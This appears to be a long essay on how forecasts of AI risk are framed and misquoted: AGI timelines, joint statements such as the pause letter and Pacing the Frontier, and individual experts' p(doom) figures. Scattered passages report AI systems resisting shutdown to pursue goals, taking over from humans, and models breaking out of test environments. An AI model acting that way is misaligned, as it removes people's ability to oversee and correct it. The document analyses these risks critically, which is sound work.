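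This history is a good reason to distrust confident dates, even from eminent people. But the site sorts predictions into "falsified" and "open", with no category for those that came true, so it can't show how often forecasters are wrong. It also lists the mathematician I. J. Good's claim that an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000 was "more probable than not" as falsified, although his wording allowed for an almost even chance of failure. Recent errors have mostly been on the side of caution, as Todd found. Readers accused him of believing company hype in his March 2025 article, but the article turned out to be too cautious.

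Critics say that Kokotajlo's date in particular keeps moving later, and for a while it did. In December 2022 his median for AGI was 2027, between four and five years away. In January 2026, about three years later, it was December 2030, still almost five years away.

The authors replied in the subtitle of their April 2026 update, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Their longer record supports this. By their own rough reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018. It moved more than 40 years earlier by the end of 2022, then later to December 2030, and then earlier again. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 that November, and back to about 2033 the following spring.

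Honest forecasting should produce revisions like these. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to push the date back has a reason to push it back today. The direction of the next revision should therefore be hard to predict, apart from the drift caused by passing time. A preacher who postpones the end of the world each time it fails to happen doesn't meet this standard, because everyone can predict that the next change will be to a later date.

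Revising a forecast in both directions doesn't make it accurate, however, since someone who overreacts to every piece of news will do the same. Mowshowitz thought that many of those who revised their dates in November should have done so months earlier, on evidence that was already public. The authors' model had also given the speed-up that METR reported at most a 1-in-25 chance. They may have been unlucky, but more likely the model understated the uncertainty, and in the same post they began looking for what was wrong with it.

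On balance, the accusation of crying wolf is weak against the authors' median forecasts but much stronger against their title. If 2027 passes uneventfully, people who have heard only "2027" will remember a false alarm, and other advocates will find it harder to get people to listen. The authors knew in April 2025 that the year in their title was earlier than any of their medians. They kept it, but a subtitle such as "one fast scenario" would have prevented most of the confusion.

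### What would count against a forecast

If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, that will be only weak evidence against the invented forecaster, who gave it a 15% chance of arriving that year. A sceptic who gave it a 1% chance would have put the probability of no AGI in 2027 at 99%, compared with the forecaster's 85%, so its absence would favour the sceptic by a factor of about 1.2. Its arrival would favour the forecaster by a factor of 15. Against someone who had given AGI a 90% chance of arriving in 2027, its absence would favour the sceptic by a factor of about ten.

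A quiet 2027 would therefore be very weak evidence against the authors' views of April 2025, when all their median forecasts were later than 2027. It would be considerably stronger evidence against their November 2026 view that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, especially if they meant a high probability by "probably".

Some evidence about a forecast arrives before its date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put its intelligence explosion between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The figure for 2025 alone would also have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. A single average also hides large differences. AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted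 level, but they estimated that the boost AI was giving to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The research boost matters more because the scenario's intelligence explosion depends on it.

The November revision can be checked even earlier, because so much of it depends on METR's estimate for one company. If new measurements show that the acceleration has faded, or that something other than AI caused most of it, the forecasters should move their dates later without waiting for 2028.

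Benchmark scores cannot settle every disagreement about when AGI will arrive. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, observed that people who expected AGI sooner tended to predict higher scores. But two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about the date. One of them may think that benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work, and high scores would not prove that person wrong.

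A deliberate slowdown wouldn't count against the recent forecasts either, since the forecasters said in advance that their dates assume none. This condition is reasonable, but it could become an excuse, because companies often hold a model back for testing and a forecaster whose date has passed will be tempted to call that a slowdown. Anyone quoting the forecast should ask now how long a delay would have to be to count as "substantial". Errors in the story's minor details wouldn't matter much, because the forecasters expected many of them. Humanity's survival through 2027 wouldn't count against the forecast, because the scenario has no attack on people before 2030.

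Advocates often quote company predictions, which can be harder to score. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says this will probably have been clearly proven false by the middle of that year. But Anthropic didn't make clear how likely it thought its prediction was. Some of its statements, such as "we expect", suggest more than 50%, while others sound weaker. If the AI doesn't arrive by early 2027, Anthropic will have made a serious error if it meant 80%, but only a slight one if it meant 20%.

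## Gathering signatures for a joint statement

Like Anthropic's prediction, the best-known joint statements on AI give no probability, so people with very different estimates can sign the same text.

Four joint statements have had the most attention since 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, is the longest and has the most specific demand. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement two months later. The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and employees of AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

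| Statement | Demand | Signers | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments should make them | 31,810, open to anyone | Extinction by name; how to tell whether a system is "more powerful" |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures | Any law, action or deadline |
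| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 134,015, open to anyone | Who would enforce the ban; how to judge consensus |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Extinction; what the tools are; any call to slow down now |

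The closest any of them comes to a probability is the "real risk" in *Pacing the Frontier*, which could mean 2% or 90%.

The totals also need dates. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on its release day and 1,324 by 2 August, when *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) described it. The superintelligence statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while another of the institute's pages gives the 134,015 in the table.

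### Why vague wording attracts signers

Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or more, and 50 of those put it above 50%. If people sign only what they believe, and treat 1% as enough for "could", then 600 will sign "AI could cause a catastrophe" and 50 will sign "AI will probably cause a catastrophe". Each name on the longer list shows only that the signer's estimate is at least 1%, even though the longer list looks like the stronger warning.

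The wording of *Pacing the Frontier* involved this kind of trade. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the text clause by clause, and Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The statement says society may need "the option to buy time". Soares wanted it to say society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version, but he thought the word "stop" would have lost the statement many signatures, and he supported the final text.

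Soares complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean risks from today's models, which sometimes break out of test environments, while signers could mean the risk that future AI might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it.

People with very different expectations could sign the resulting text. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes two of them. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gives a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. Dean Ball of OpenAI expects that with even moderate prudence things will probably go "extraordinarily well". A campaigner who cites the statement as evidence of how likely catastrophe is would be attributing the same view to both men.

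Softer wording doesn't always win people over. Ball had objected to the superintelligence statement the year before, and Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* follows the argument. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. The condition about safety worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the drafters added the condition to appeal to people like Ball. Whether a vague demand attracts readers or puts them off depends on how harsh a version of it they imagine.

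Max Tegmark defended the vagueness by pointing out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a child labour law is far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's argument is a good defence of campaigning for a goal before working out the details. But once someone proposes a particular law, the campaign can't assume that everyone who signed the vague statement supports it.

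### Why experts signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer from MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the letter could affect the public.

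The signers' motives varied. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference when a thousand signatures wouldn't. Others wanted the public to pay attention. But every signer the students heard from agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

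Struckman and Kupiec report, without giving an exact count, that only "a few" interviewees shared the letter's focus on threats to humanity's existence, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalypse they thought parts of it described. However, the letter's stated fears also included machines flooding us with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control of civilisation. Many interviewees worried about misinformation, and most mentioned lost jobs, so they shared part of the letter's case even if they rejected the rest.

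The study was a university course paper that wasn't peer reviewed, and it acknowledges an "exceptionally small sample size". People with unusual reasons for signing may also have been keener to explain them. The study therefore can't show what share of all signers had doubts, but a few clear cases are enough to show that a signature doesn't guarantee agreement.

The example of the 1,000 researchers was also too simple, because people sometimes sign statements they don't fully agree with. Vardi signed a letter that expressed more alarm than he felt. Soares signed the superintelligence statement, although he would have written a different one, because he didn't want to argue with allies over small differences. So someone who signs a long or compromise text may be more or less concerned than the text suggests.

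A statement's length affects how closely a signature reflects the signer's views. Benjamin Rosman, another interviewee, said that nobody agrees with everything in a document like the pause letter, and that he had weighed it up and agreed on average. Someone who signs a single sentence has fewer claims to weigh and has almost certainly read it. *Pacing the Frontier* is also short, and Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed it for the "very simple reason" that he agrees with it.

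The Future of Life Institute was open about most of this in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published nine days after the date on the letter. The institute explained that its staff had written the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first saw the letter when asked to sign it. The institute also acknowledged that not all signers agreed "a hundred percent", and that pranksters or opponents had added some people's names without permission.

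### People who are not on the list

Critics could object to the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey because the number of people invited was known. A joint statement usually has no known response rate, because its organisers rarely publish how many people they asked or how many declined, and most of those who might have signed were never asked. Anyone who dismisses a survey for its response rate and then cites a list of signers is relying on weaker evidence of what the field thinks.

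The share of potential signers who signed is easiest to estimate for *Pacing the Frontier*, because its signers worked for a small number of companies. Andrew Trask compared the number of signers on the evening of its release with staff numbers from LinkedIn. By his count, which Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, 1.9% at Google DeepMind and about 4% across the three.

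These percentages are rough because the Google signers include at least one person from Google Cloud, while the staff total appears to cover only Google DeepMind. More importantly, the remaining 96% includes people who agreed with the statement but hadn't heard of it, people who were afraid to sign and people who thought it was nonsense. Saying that 96% of staff refused to sign would be as misleading as saying that AI companies' employees agree with the statement.

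A copy of the list from the first day shows 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic and 267 were anonymous. The signers included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so calling them all AI researchers is wrong.

Some people who don't sign a statement are as worried as those who do. Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it "deeply flawed", but he signed both the Center for AI Safety's sentence and the superintelligence statement. Ball rejected the superintelligence statement and signed *Pacing the Frontier* nine months later. Each had objected to the remedy in the statement he declined. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, had a more basic disagreement. He called the superintelligence statement a "Stop AI" letter and, according to Mowshowitz, did not expect even AGI soon. Meta's leaders did not sign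 the Center for AI Safety's sentence in 2023, and the center reported their absence without giving a reason. Three years later, Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Opponents can also collect signatures. Willison reports that four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Microsoft led a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 235 companies behind it included Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI later signed it and also publicly supported *Pacing the Frontier*, so the two lists don't divide the industry into opposing camps. Comparing 235 companies with 1,324 employees wouldn't show which view is more common.

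### How a list becomes a consensus

Organisations and journalists often describe a list of signers as if it were a finding. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety called its signers a coalition "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show that these people consider it one, but not that they are right. The release's headline began "Top AI Scientists Warn", although the signers also included climate scientists, philosophers and a former president of Estonia. In a newsletter the following week, the center described them more accurately as "AI scientists and notable public figures".

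The same thing happened to the superintelligence statement. The Daily Beast captioned a picture "Experts warn that AI could trigger a human extinction" in an article about a list of signatories that included royals, politicians and television personalities. The statement's introduction lists extinction last among its concerns, after economic obsolescence and loss of freedom, and its demand doesn't mention extinction.

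Tristan Harris, who signed, wrote that "an important global consensus is emerging". A list of signatures can't show a consensus, because it leaves out everyone who disagrees. In the statement, "consensus" refers instead to the scientific agreement about safety that would have to exist before anyone lifted the ban. There is no such agreement, but that may be because scientists are divided, not because they agree that superintelligence would be a disaster.

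*Pacing the Frontier* prompted similar claims. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Fortune that there was "such strong consensus on this point" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). As Johnston also said, it is striking that chief scientists at rival companies agreed on a text, but it is unknown whether most of their colleagues agree.

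Reports of what the signers wanted were less accurate. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented a request for tools as a demand to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, by contrast, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Each description fits some signers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while one of his colleagues wrote elsewhere that she did not favour stopping. Senator Bernie Sanders described the statement as a call for "a pause button", which is fairly close to the text. He then cited it in a letter demanding that the companies pause immediately, a demand that is not in the text.

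An accurate summary can be short: "More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development, in case that becomes necessary."

### What names can do that survey figures can't

The organisers of these statements aimed to encourage discussion, not to measure opinion. The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's sentence, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed hope that the statement would bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

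Surveys are poorly suited to creating common knowledge. A young researcher who privately puts the risk at 10% may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. From an anonymous survey, she can learn that many people in her field share her worry, but not whether her head of department does. If she sees her head of department's name on a public statement, she knows that she can raise the subject at work, and her head of department knows that she knows. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* to help establish this kind of "common knowledge".

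People who sign by name also put their reputations behind the claim, and others can ask them to explain it. Struckman and Kupiec could find out what signers of the pause letter thought only because the letter named them. The 267 anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier* add to the total but can't be held accountable for what they signed.

Politicians may also notice who signed. One reader who commented on Mowshowitz's article, and who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that credible public statements give policymakers political cover to act. Another doubted this, recalling that physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons had little influence. A badly judged statement can also do harm. Mowshowitz was at first glad about the pause letter but now thinks he was wrong to be, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who raises the dangers of advanced AI as someone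 who wanted a pause in 2023.

On balance the defence is convincing. Before May 2023, a sceptic could say that no serious person in the industry worried about extinction. The heads of three leading AI companies refuted that by signing a one-sentence statement. One well-chosen signatory would have been enough, so the length of the list matters much less than campaigners tend to suggest.

### Writing a report instead of a statement

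Experts can also publish together without hiding their disagreements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for the series. The British government commissioned the report, and a secretariat within the UK AI Security Institute supports the work, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. An advisory panel has one nominee each from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia, for example, nominated a research director from its national science agency. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists four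 Australian civil society and industry groups that also contributed.

The panel gave only technical feedback (Bengio, 2026), and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. The independent experts who wrote the report, chaired by Bengio, had full discretion over its content, so a government could argue against a finding but not veto it.

When contributors disagree about a claim, a joint statement has to omit it or make it vague enough for everyone, because people who can't accept the wording won't sign. A report can describe the dispute instead. If some contributors think that people could lose control of AI within a few years and others find the idea implausible, the report can include both views and the reasons for them, and nobody has to leave.

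The report also has weaknesses. Bengio signed both the 2023 sentence and the superintelligence statement, and the Future of Life Institute consulted him on the pause letter, so sceptics may doubt his neutrality as chair. Contributing to a long report doesn't mean endorsing every line, so "100 experts warn" would misdescribe this list as badly as the others. Phrases such as "some experts" also don't show what share of experts hold a view. The report can explain why researchers disagree, but a reader still needs a survey to learn how many are on each side.

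## Quoting one expert's probability

Journalists and campaigners like to quote a named expert's estimate because it includes both a probability, which joint statements leave out, and a name, which anonymous surveys leave out. But "10%" means little unless the audience also knows the outcome, the time limit, any condition the speaker attached (such as "if nobody slows down"), and whether the figure is the speaker's own view or one adjusted towards what colleagues think.

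### Geoffrey Hinton's figures

Hinton's public estimates show why all four matter. In an interview published in March 2023, CBS asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed, put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", and added that it was "not inconceivable". News articles repeated the last phrase without the rest, so their readers saw a warning but not that he had declined to give a number. A forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, reproduces the exchange for that reason.

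Hinton has since given many estimates. 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, dates his first 10% estimate to 2023 and reports his latest range. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a wider range from 2023. 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) covers his appearance on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026.

| When | Hinton's figure | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
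| 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity |
| 2023 | 10% to 50% | AI destroying humanity |
| 2024 | Over 50%, or 10% to 20% | The "existential threat", with no time limit |
| September 2026 | 10% is reasonable, 1% would be silly | AI killing everyone within ten years |
| October 2026 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction in the coming decades |

Hinton himself explained the two figures from 2024. He thought the risk was above 50% but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave the 10% to 20% figure to try to account for "the opinions of everybody I know".

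Hinton can honestly give both figures because they measure different things. The higher one is what he concludes from the arguments. The lower one is what he would bet on after treating other informed people's disagreement as evidence that he might be wrong. The lower figure is the better choice for a best guess, but readers need the higher one to see how far experts disagree. For example, if three colleagues privately put a risk at 60%, 10% and 2%, and each then adopts the group's average, a journalist who phones all three will hear 24% every time and report a consensus that doesn't exist.

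*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only Hinton's "more than 50 percent". It correctly describes this as his personal estimate but omits the much lower range that he gave in the same answer and thought more plausible. Most news reports give only the 10% to 20% range, without indicating that Hinton's own view is more pessimistic.

Quoting the familiar "10% to 20%" can also hide a change in Hinton's timeline. On *Newsnight*, he said he used to think such a catastrophe was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. A listener who hears the same range in both 2024 and 2026 will assume nothing has changed. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of another talk, is unusual in giving a time frame with the estimate, a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years.

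Hinton has called such figures wild guesses, and in October he told the *Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and compared the situation to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which people would refuse to get into. Quoting him as if he had measured the risk misrepresents him, even when the number is quoted correctly.

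### One view, two headlines

Conditions cause more trouble than any other detail, because an expert may give a probability for one event and then another that applies only if the first event happens. In the online discussion of the 2026 summit survey, a commenter asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead gave a roughly 35% chance of AI takeover in that time. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen after a takeover. Greenblatt thinks literal extinction would then be about 25% likely.

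The overall probability of extinction by this route is the product of the two:

P(takeover within ten years, then extinction) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

Shlegeris estimates a 35% chance of AI takeover and a 25% chance of human extinction given takeover. A newspaper could report this view as "AI researcher sees 35% chance of AI takeover" or "AI researcher sees 9% chance of AI wiping out humanity". His p(doom) is at least 35% if "doom" includes disempowerment. If it means only extinction, the figure from these takeovers is about 9%. A writer who quoted the 25% without the words "given takeover" would nearly triple his estimate of extinction.

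The second headline needs more care than the first. Shlegeris never said 9%, so the writer should make clear who multiplied his 35% by Greenblatt's 25%. The two figures also cover different periods. The 35% is for the next ten years, but the 25% covers extinction at any time in the 300 years after a takeover, excluding cases where people make an informed choice to die out. "A 9% chance of extinction within ten years" would therefore be too high. The 9% also leaves out takeovers after the first ten years, so it isn't Shlegeris's total for extinction from AI.

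Greenblatt also expects about half of the people now alive to die if AI takes over. Multiplying that by the 35% chance of takeover gives the average living person a 17.5% chance of dying from one. Few readers would guess that all three figures follow from the same person's estimates.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. Maxwell (2026) reproduces his posts in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

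In a reply, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we" really do believe AI could kill all humans. He gave a probability only for himself, writing that "I personally" think the chance is over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that he considered the risk from existing models low.

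Coxon's deadline was around 2030 and Hubinger's was 2036. Both used the word "decade", which is probably why Shendruk, after quoting Hubinger correctly, gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030.

Other researchers quickly supported them. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that senior employees were generally the most concerned. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios also quotes him as saying that if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die. Hinton gave his *Newsnight* interview the day after the resignation.

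The American government was mostly dismissive. Constantin reports that a Pentagon official called the warning a "doom loop". In *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, Constantin (2026) reports that by 11 September President Trump had said he had no concerns about AI extinction, while American lawmakers, AI company staff and the European Union were calling for limits. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. Senator Sanders arranged a briefing for his colleagues on the dangers of AI. On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House.

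In an interview reported by 澎湃新闻's *“我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测”，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that Hinton's 10% has no scientific basis. He said it is only a famous scientist's intuition and misleads the public because it looks authoritative. Like Giansiracusa's complaint about made-up numbers, this is a reason to distrust the 10% but not to think the risk is smaller.

Headlines about the episode kept only some of the qualifications. Maxwell's headline kept the outcome, the ten-year limit and the attribution to one researcher, but changed "over 10%" to "10%". Hubinger's view that current models pose little risk appears only in the article. A subheading in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) included a researcher's warning that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years, but omitted the probability.

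Other reports attributed views to people who hadn't expressed them. 凤凰网科技 attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon and called him a top safety researcher, although he had worked on pretraining. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented Christiano as supporting a warning about extinction, but the words it relied on were about loss of control.

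### Paul Christiano's warning in November

Two months later, Christiano explained his view at length in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he considered the loss of human self-determination a terrible outcome even if nobody died.

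He was reluctant to say exactly what "high" meant. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because governments might intervene, though he thought the risk would still be exceptionally high.

On 16 November Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published an interview in which Christiano gave shorter-term figures:

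| Event within one year | Condition | Christiano's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence | Developers don't slow down | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |
| AI takes over | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| AI takes over | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | "Significantly more" than 10% |

These figures are consistent with the coin flip, since he told the Toronto audience that much of the danger lies beyond the first year. The middle figure is vaguer than it looks, because a person who thinks in factors of ten might call anything above about 3% "more like" 10% than 1%.

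The interview is titled "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of AI having that ability, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the title for a prediction that AI will overthrow the government.

Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, keeps the outcome and the time limit but simplifies the estimate. It also opens with the board member's position, although he had stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. The line below the headline corrects that impression, but many people will see only the headline. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) is better because its full headline includes the condition "if Labs Fail to Take Proactive Steps".

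Wells's subheading overstated the warning by reporting that a top researcher had said AI "will probably kill most of us". Even with development at full speed, a 50% chance of takeover and a less than certain chance that most people would then die combine to less than 50%. Wells may have been thinking of another remark, in which Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. But the most likely cause of death can still be improbable. If someone has a 25% chance of dying because of AI, a 20% chance of dying from heart disease and smaller chances of dying from many other causes, AI is the most likely cause, but they will probably die from something else.

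By contrast, Nichols (2026) covered the same lectures under the headline *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, which leaves out the sentence that Christiano introduced as his most important. A fair summary can include both the number and its condition: "Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI takes control from humanity within three years if companies develop it as fast as they can."

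### Lists of p(doom) values

Several websites collect these estimates in one place. A few entries from two such lists show that the figures are not comparable, even though they look it.

| Person | Figure | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | About 20% | Her own death from AI before 2100 |
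| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute | 50% | Doom, if somebody creates superintelligence |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 50% | AI wiping out humanity at any time |

Irving and Mostaque both say 50%, but they are estimating different things. Irving's figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence. If he thought the chance of that was only 40%, his overall estimate of the risk from superintelligence would be 20%. Because the five entries don't all estimate the same thing, their average would not be the probability of any particular outcome.

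The dates are unreliable as well. An online list with 39 names dates Legg's estimate to May 2025, but he gave it in 2011. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure had risen from about 20% to over 80% in two years, so an old estimate can be far from what someone thinks now.

People get on these lists by stating a probability in public, not through sampling, and strong opinions attract more interviews and attention. Of the 39 people listed, 13 gave 50% or more. In the 2023 ESPAI, only one in ten respondents gave a probability of at least 25% to an extremely bad long-run outcome. The list also includes a live streamer, two technology journalists and a podcast host, whose numbers aren't expert estimates of AI risk.

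*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes better-qualified people but selects them more narrowly, since all of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The page warns that their numbers may not be "anywhere close to reality" and complains that people in Silicon Valley trade them like baseball cards. It argues that the numbers still amount to experts throughout the field reporting an emergency, but a list with no sceptics can't show that the alarm extends throughout the field.

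### The lowest estimates

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01%, less than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. His main reason is that intelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves, since animals got that drive from evolution and engineers needn't give it to AI.

The usual reply is that a system with no desire to survive might still resist shutdown in order to achieve some other goal, an argument known as instrumental convergence. LeCun's estimate therefore depends on whether engineers can build systems that don't reason this way, or can stop those that do. Quoting only a number, whether "0.01%" or "90%", hides this disagreement.

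Grady Booch, a software engineer, compared the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. The computer scientist known as 15 put the probability of extinction by 2100 at less than 1%, expecting that humanity would always find ways to intervene. This figure already includes an assumption about how society will respond. Someone who shared all of 15's views about the technology but trusted governments less could arrive at a far higher number.

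Some critics reject the arguments without offering a probability of their own. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or text for them to answer. With their title, they make the more serious charge that no evidence could count against the predictions. That charge applies best to forecasts without a time limit. Christiano's estimate for the next three years is easier to test, though at even odds, three years without the predicted event would be only modest evidence against it.

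A message that quotes only worried experts should not call them "the experts", and a company that quotes only LeCun should not present his view as typical. The quarter of ESPAI respondents who answered 0% in 2022 are better evidence than LeCun's view that low estimates are common.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many of the best-known high estimates come from people who work for AI companies or used to. Some critics say these warnings advertise the product. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that people will assume a technology able to end civilisation can also handle office email, just when companies need investors to cover enormous costs. Anthropic was then preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

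The third is a bid for favourable regulation. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) describes how American airlines gained control of their regulatory board, which approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Large AI companies might likewise accept strict rules if the rules kept out smaller rivals.

Alexander replied in October 2026 that all these stories are "clearly false". He gave three arguments, and they are not equally strong.

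His first point is that experts with no ties to large AI companies are just as concerned. He cites ESPAI's 2024 respondents, who were mostly academics, along with Hinton and Bengio. He also names people who gave up money to speak out, which people don't usually do to advertise a product. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested.

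However, the evidence shows that many outsiders are worried, but it doesn't show that they are "just as" worried, because Alexander doesn't compare company staff with everyone else. Field's survey of 111 people slightly supports him, since respondents in industry were a little more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated. Alexander also lists Christiano among those who left OpenAI, but doesn't mention that Christiano had joined its foundation's board the month before. He quotes Hinton's "between 10% and 50%" beside Kokotajlo's 80% without giving a time frame for either.

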